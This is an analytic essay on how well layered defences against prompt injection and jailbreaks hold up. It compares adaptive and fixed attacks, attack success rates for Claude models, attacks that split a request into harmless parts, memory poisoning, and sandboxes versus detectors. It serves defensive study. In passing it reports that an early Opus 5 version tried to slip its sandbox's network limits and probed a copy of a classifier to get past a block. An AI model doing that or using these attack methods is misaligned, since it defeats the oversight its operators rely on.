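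The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly why the fixed tests misled people. With no added defence, the model resisted the fixed attack every time, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Any detector added to it would therefore have had a perfect 0% attack success rate on the fixed test. Against adaptive attacks, PIGuard reduced the success rate to 49%, while PromptGuard left it at 75%.

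The automated attacker had some advantages that the supplier would not have. It could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and see how confident a detector was that the text was malicious. But the competition's participants did not know which defences they faced, and at least one person beat every challenge. Most of their attempts failed, though the low success rate per attempt did not prevent an eventual breach. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model.

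The defences did slow the attacker down. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 attempts without a defence, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. If the supplier rewrites the page once a night, that search would take about two weeks without a defence and six and a half weeks with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure delay, and they argue that a defence is not secure if it can be broken with a day of ordinary computing. Still, an extra month could be useful to a department that reads its logs.

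None of the 12 defences is a sandbox or a team of guard agents. The researchers also left out systems that plan their actions before reading any outside text, because the attacks would nearly always fail against them, though such systems suit only some tasks. Guard agents are more like the detectors, because both are models that read text an attacker may have influenced. Until someone tests AutoDefense and MAS-Guard with adaptive attacks, the low success rates of fixed attacks against them deserve the same caution.

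### What a fair test needs

A fair test should use an attacker who knows how the defence works. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with it. Security engineers have long assumed that the enemy knows the design, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to an 1883 article on military ciphers by Auguste Kerckhoffs.

The attacker also needs repeated tries. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each try had an independent 0.1% chance, about 9.5% of attacks would succeed within 100 tries, but because 0.1% is a rounded figure, the expected rate could be anywhere from 5% to 14%. These results are therefore too imprecise to show whether the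 attacker learned much from each failure.

Results for other Claude models vary widely, partly because the tests differ:

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
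| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 63% for Opus 4.5. The fall to 5% or 6% for Opus 4.7 is a large improvement if both figures come from the same version of the benchmark. The 2.0% for Opus 5 does not extend that trend, because it comes from a different test with far fewer tries. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the new test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced the old one because Claude models had almost reached its limit.

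The agent's job can matter more than the number of tries. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A purchasing department whose web reader clicks through suppliers' sites should therefore not rely on a coding test score.

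Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, reports how often attacks succeeded against agents that use a web browser. Without safeguards and with extended reasoning, the rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8, 29.7% for Mythos 5, 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Rates varied this widely even among one company's models, so a test of one model is a poor guide to another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that with Anthropic's safeguards added, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. This is an excellent result, but zero in 129 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2% in scenarios like these.

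Reports of attack success also need to state what their percentages measure. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the company reported that 1% of attacks succeeded. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk. The average is one success per environment, but someone responsible for a particular system needs to know whether the attacker succeeded once in every environment or every time in 1% of them.

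Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they differ in what they measure and publish. Tests of teams of agents are even scarcer. Before publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had another of its models review the section on the model's behaviour. The review found that the section did not cover how Opus 5 directs other agents, and that early measurements suggested Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims without checking them. Anthropic says it plans to add tests of such settings.

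### The best attack and the average attack

A fair test also needs several kinds of attack, and harmless requests to reveal what the defence costs. In their September 2026 review, Mia and colleagues used nine published jailbreak methods, with 50 harmful requests for each, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured refusals on 250 harmless prompts. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Average attack success | Success of the best attack | Harmless prompts refused |
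|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 76% | 8.0% |
| Examples of safe refusals (ICD) | 20.2% | 66% | 7.2% |
| Model evaluates its own answer | 17.8% | 44% | 5.2% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 18% | 6.4% |
| Rewording the user's prompt | 0.7% | 2% | 33.2% |

An attacker can choose the best method, so the second column of results is more realistic than the first. ICD stopped three of the nine methods completely, and a test that used only those three would have made it look perfect. The true risk could be higher than the second column suggests, because an attacker can try all nine methods on the same request.

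SafeProbing, which checks for signs of danger while the model is writing, had the best balance on Llama and added about 14% to the response time. On Qwen3.5-4B, the other model tested, it almost doubled the response time and more than tripled the share of harmless prompts refused, from 2.4% to 7.6%. Aligner, which uses a second model to revise unsafe answers, reduced average jailbreak success on Llama to 4.2%. But it raised the success rate of harmful requests made without a jailbreak from 2.5% to 23.8%.

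The defences had such mixed results that, when Mia and colleagues combined security, usefulness and speed into one score, using no defence ranked among the top three set-ups for both models. The score weights all three equally, so an organisation that cares mostly about security would rank the set-ups differently.

The review's tests of agents are less encouraging than the tests of answers. In one, the MINJA attack planted instructions in an agent's memory. When the model evaluated its own final answer, no attack succeeded by that measure, but 96% of the stored memories were unsafe, and the agent retrieved the planted material every time. Among the 63 defences that Mia and colleagues catalogued, those for communication between agents mostly monitor or check messages rather than control who may send what. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers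 and also found that attacks spreading between agents were among the least covered by defences.

### Requests split into harmless-looking parts

An attacker can also split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, did this with 520 harmful requests, had a model answer the questions separately, and combined the answers. This worked 92.7% to 95.4% of the time on four of the six models tested, and 86.2% and 77.5% of the time on the other two. Asking directly worked 4% to 26% of the time.

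On one of the six models, a well-known role-playing jailbreak worked as well as splitting. The models were old, including GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2, and a single automated judge decided which attacks succeeded, so the success rates are no guide to how current models would do. The weakness itself does not depend on the age of the model.

A guard that reads one message at a time has nothing to block, because each part of the request is harmless on its own. Making the guard stricter would mostly stop honest users who ask the same questions. CoopGuard, which adds up suspicion over a conversation, would have the same difficulty if each part added almost nothing to the total. The guard needs to read the parts together, either by comparing all the answers with the original request or by checking the assembled result.

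This is harder when the user assembles the pieces. An employee might ask the purchasing system for a blank invoice layout on Monday, a list of typical office supplies on Tuesday and a polite payment reminder on Wednesday. Only a guard with a record of each user's past requests could connect these requests, and it would also find many honest employees who had made all three.

Sequences of actions raise the same problem. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that each tool call can look harmless while the whole sequence is unsafe. A sandbox that tracks data, such as FLOWSH, has an advantage here because its labels follow the data through any number of harmless-looking steps, and it does not depend on inferring anyone's intention.

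### The arithmetic of two checks

Since every defence misses something, the usual advice is to use more than one. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first misses 100. If the second check's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of all attacks get through. If both checks find the same attacks difficult, the second might miss 60 of the 100, and then 6% get through. In general:

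*share that passes both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses*

The second check therefore removes 90% of the remaining attacks in one case and only 40% in the other. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate only when the errors are independent, and models often make the same mistakes.

The arrangement of the checks matters too. The calculation assumes that either check can block a request by itself. To save money and avoid false blocks, some systems use the second check only to review what the first has flagged. In that arrangement, an attack that the first check misses never reaches the second. If each check also wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, the results are:

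| Arrangement | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, overlapping errors | Harmless requests blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 1% | 6% | 9.75% |
| Second check must confirm the first | 19% | 14% | 0.25% |

Two checks in the second arrangement miss more attacks than one check alone. Claude Code's auto mode uses this arrangement but compensates with a strict first stage. Buyers of a "two-stage" filter therefore need to know which arrangement it uses and how strict the first stage is.

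These percentages are averages over a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for an attack in the 1% that passes both checks, then reuses it. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several stacked detectors. In their tests of MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injection, adaptive attacks succeeded in 96% of scenarios without a detector and 64% with PIGuard in front of the model. PIGuard left about two-thirds of the successful attacks, close to the 60% in the example above. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 38%.

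### Checks that fail for different reasons

Combining two defences is most useful when getting past one does not help the attacker get past the other. A checker reads text, so the right wording can mislead it. A sandbox's network rules do not depend on wording, but they cannot detect whether a permitted email is honest.

Two incidents at Anthropic suggest that sandboxes and checkers may stop different failures. After an exercise in which Claude Code sent out an employee's credentials, Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented this. In the Cowork leak, the sandbox did not help. A checker might have noticed that the agent was uploading files with a stranger's key, but nobody tested that.

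The Opus 5 system card describes an early version of the model that tried to get around its sandbox's network restrictions to search the web. The attempt failed because the sandbox did not have the flaw the attempt relied on. The same version also worked around a classifier that had wrongly blocked its code, by running a copy of the classifier to find out what was triggering the block. Anthropic found attempts to get around classifiers or network limits in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

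Combining a sandbox with a checker multiplies their protection only against attacks that both can stop. Suppose half of the attacks on the purchasing system need an outside connection, which the sandbox always blocks, and half aim at a harmful answer, which only the checker can catch. If the checker misses 10% of the harmful answers, 5% of all attacks succeed. A better sandbox would not lower that figure, because all of the successful attacks produce harmful answers.

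Less evidence supports combining models from different families. PIGuard is a small classifier of a different design from the Llama model behind it, and most successful attacks still got past both. Anthropic's classifier worked better with a probe of the model's internal activity than with a second classifier. Adding a check that uses a different kind of evidence seems to help more than adding a different developer's model, but very few comparisons support this.

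Layers can also interfere with each other. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 pass some conversations to the older Opus 4.8, which scores lower on several measures of good behaviour. With this safeguard on, the system did slightly worse on some of those measures than Opus 5 alone. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and so could do less damage.

Combining three weak defences may be no better than using one. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe their IBM team's 2025 tests of two commercial agent products. The developers of one, a programming assistant, had relied on user approval, a list of permitted commands and the company's existing cloud security. Malicious text could be invisible to the person approving the task, some permitted commands could do more than the developers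 realised, and the container had access to internal storage. The same attack could therefore pass all three layers. A buyer should ask what each layer would stop on its own.

### What the extra layers cost

Extra checks interrupt more legitimate work. Suppose agents read 20 tool outputs to compare copper prices, and a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. About 18% of harmless comparisons will then trigger an alarm. Adding a second check with the same error rate, but whose mistakes are independent of the first's, raises the figure to about 33%. A poor detector can do much more damage. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adding either the Protect AI or the PIGuard detector to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 74% to 39%.

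Delay depends on the type of check. A network rule takes almost no time, and a checker can sometimes work while the agent is still writing. Methods that query the model many times are much slower. In tests by Mia and colleagues, SmoothLLM, which repeats each request with small random changes, increased the response time on Qwen3.5-4B from 72 to 825 seconds. Plain harmful requests also succeeded more often with it than without it. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens, and that no single strategy does well on robustness, cost, coverage and scale together.

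It makes sense for the department to add the cheap, fixed limits first, since they apply to every task and do not depend on interpreting anyone's wording. It can then reserve its slower checks for outgoing emails and payments.

### Are layered defences good enough?

ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that a resistant model, probes for injections and auto mode together bring the success rate of prompt injection down to about zero. Microsoft and Google also layer their defences. PYMNTS lists Microsoft's as hardened prompts, Spotlighting, a detection service and FIDES, which controls where information may flow. Adaptive attacks beat Spotlighting in the 2025 retest, but FIDES does not depend on a model noticing the attack, so the combination may stop attacks that Spotlighting alone would not.

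The alternatives to automated checks are often worse. The paid testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands that auto mode would have stopped. Anthropic also argues that refusing to use agents means giving up more as they take on work that used to require a whole team. Even Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks beat every detector they tried, consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. A few successful attacks a year may be tolerable if the worst likely outcome is a wrong price in a table that a buyer will read anyway.

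OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic writes that protection inside the model "will never be 100% effective" and cannot be the only defence. In April 2026, it acted on a similar concern by holding back Claude Mythos Preview because of the damage the model could do if something went wrong.

The figures for Opus 4.7 show why the possible damage matters. Suppose an attacker who makes 100 adaptive attempts has a 5.5% chance of success. If a successful attack costs the department £1,000, the expected loss is £55 per attacker, which hardly justifies slowing everyone down. If it causes an irreversible payment of £200,000, the expected loss is £11,000 per attacker. With ten such attackers whose chances of success are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 43%.

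Both positions can be right, because they apply to different actions. Layers of model-based checks are a reasonable defence for work that someone can inspect and undo, but they are not enough for a payment, a deleted archive or a leaked price list, where one successful attack in thousands of attempts does permanent harm. Jing and colleagues note that researchers increasingly turn to containment for actions with real side effects, and suggest that separating permissions and memory may stay effective longer than filtering prompts.

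For the purchasing department, that means letting models check price comparisons but allowing payments only to suppliers on a fixed list. Adding a supplier to the list should require a step that no agent can perform, such as a phone call from the finance office to a number it already has. Otherwise, the attacker will try to get onto the list.
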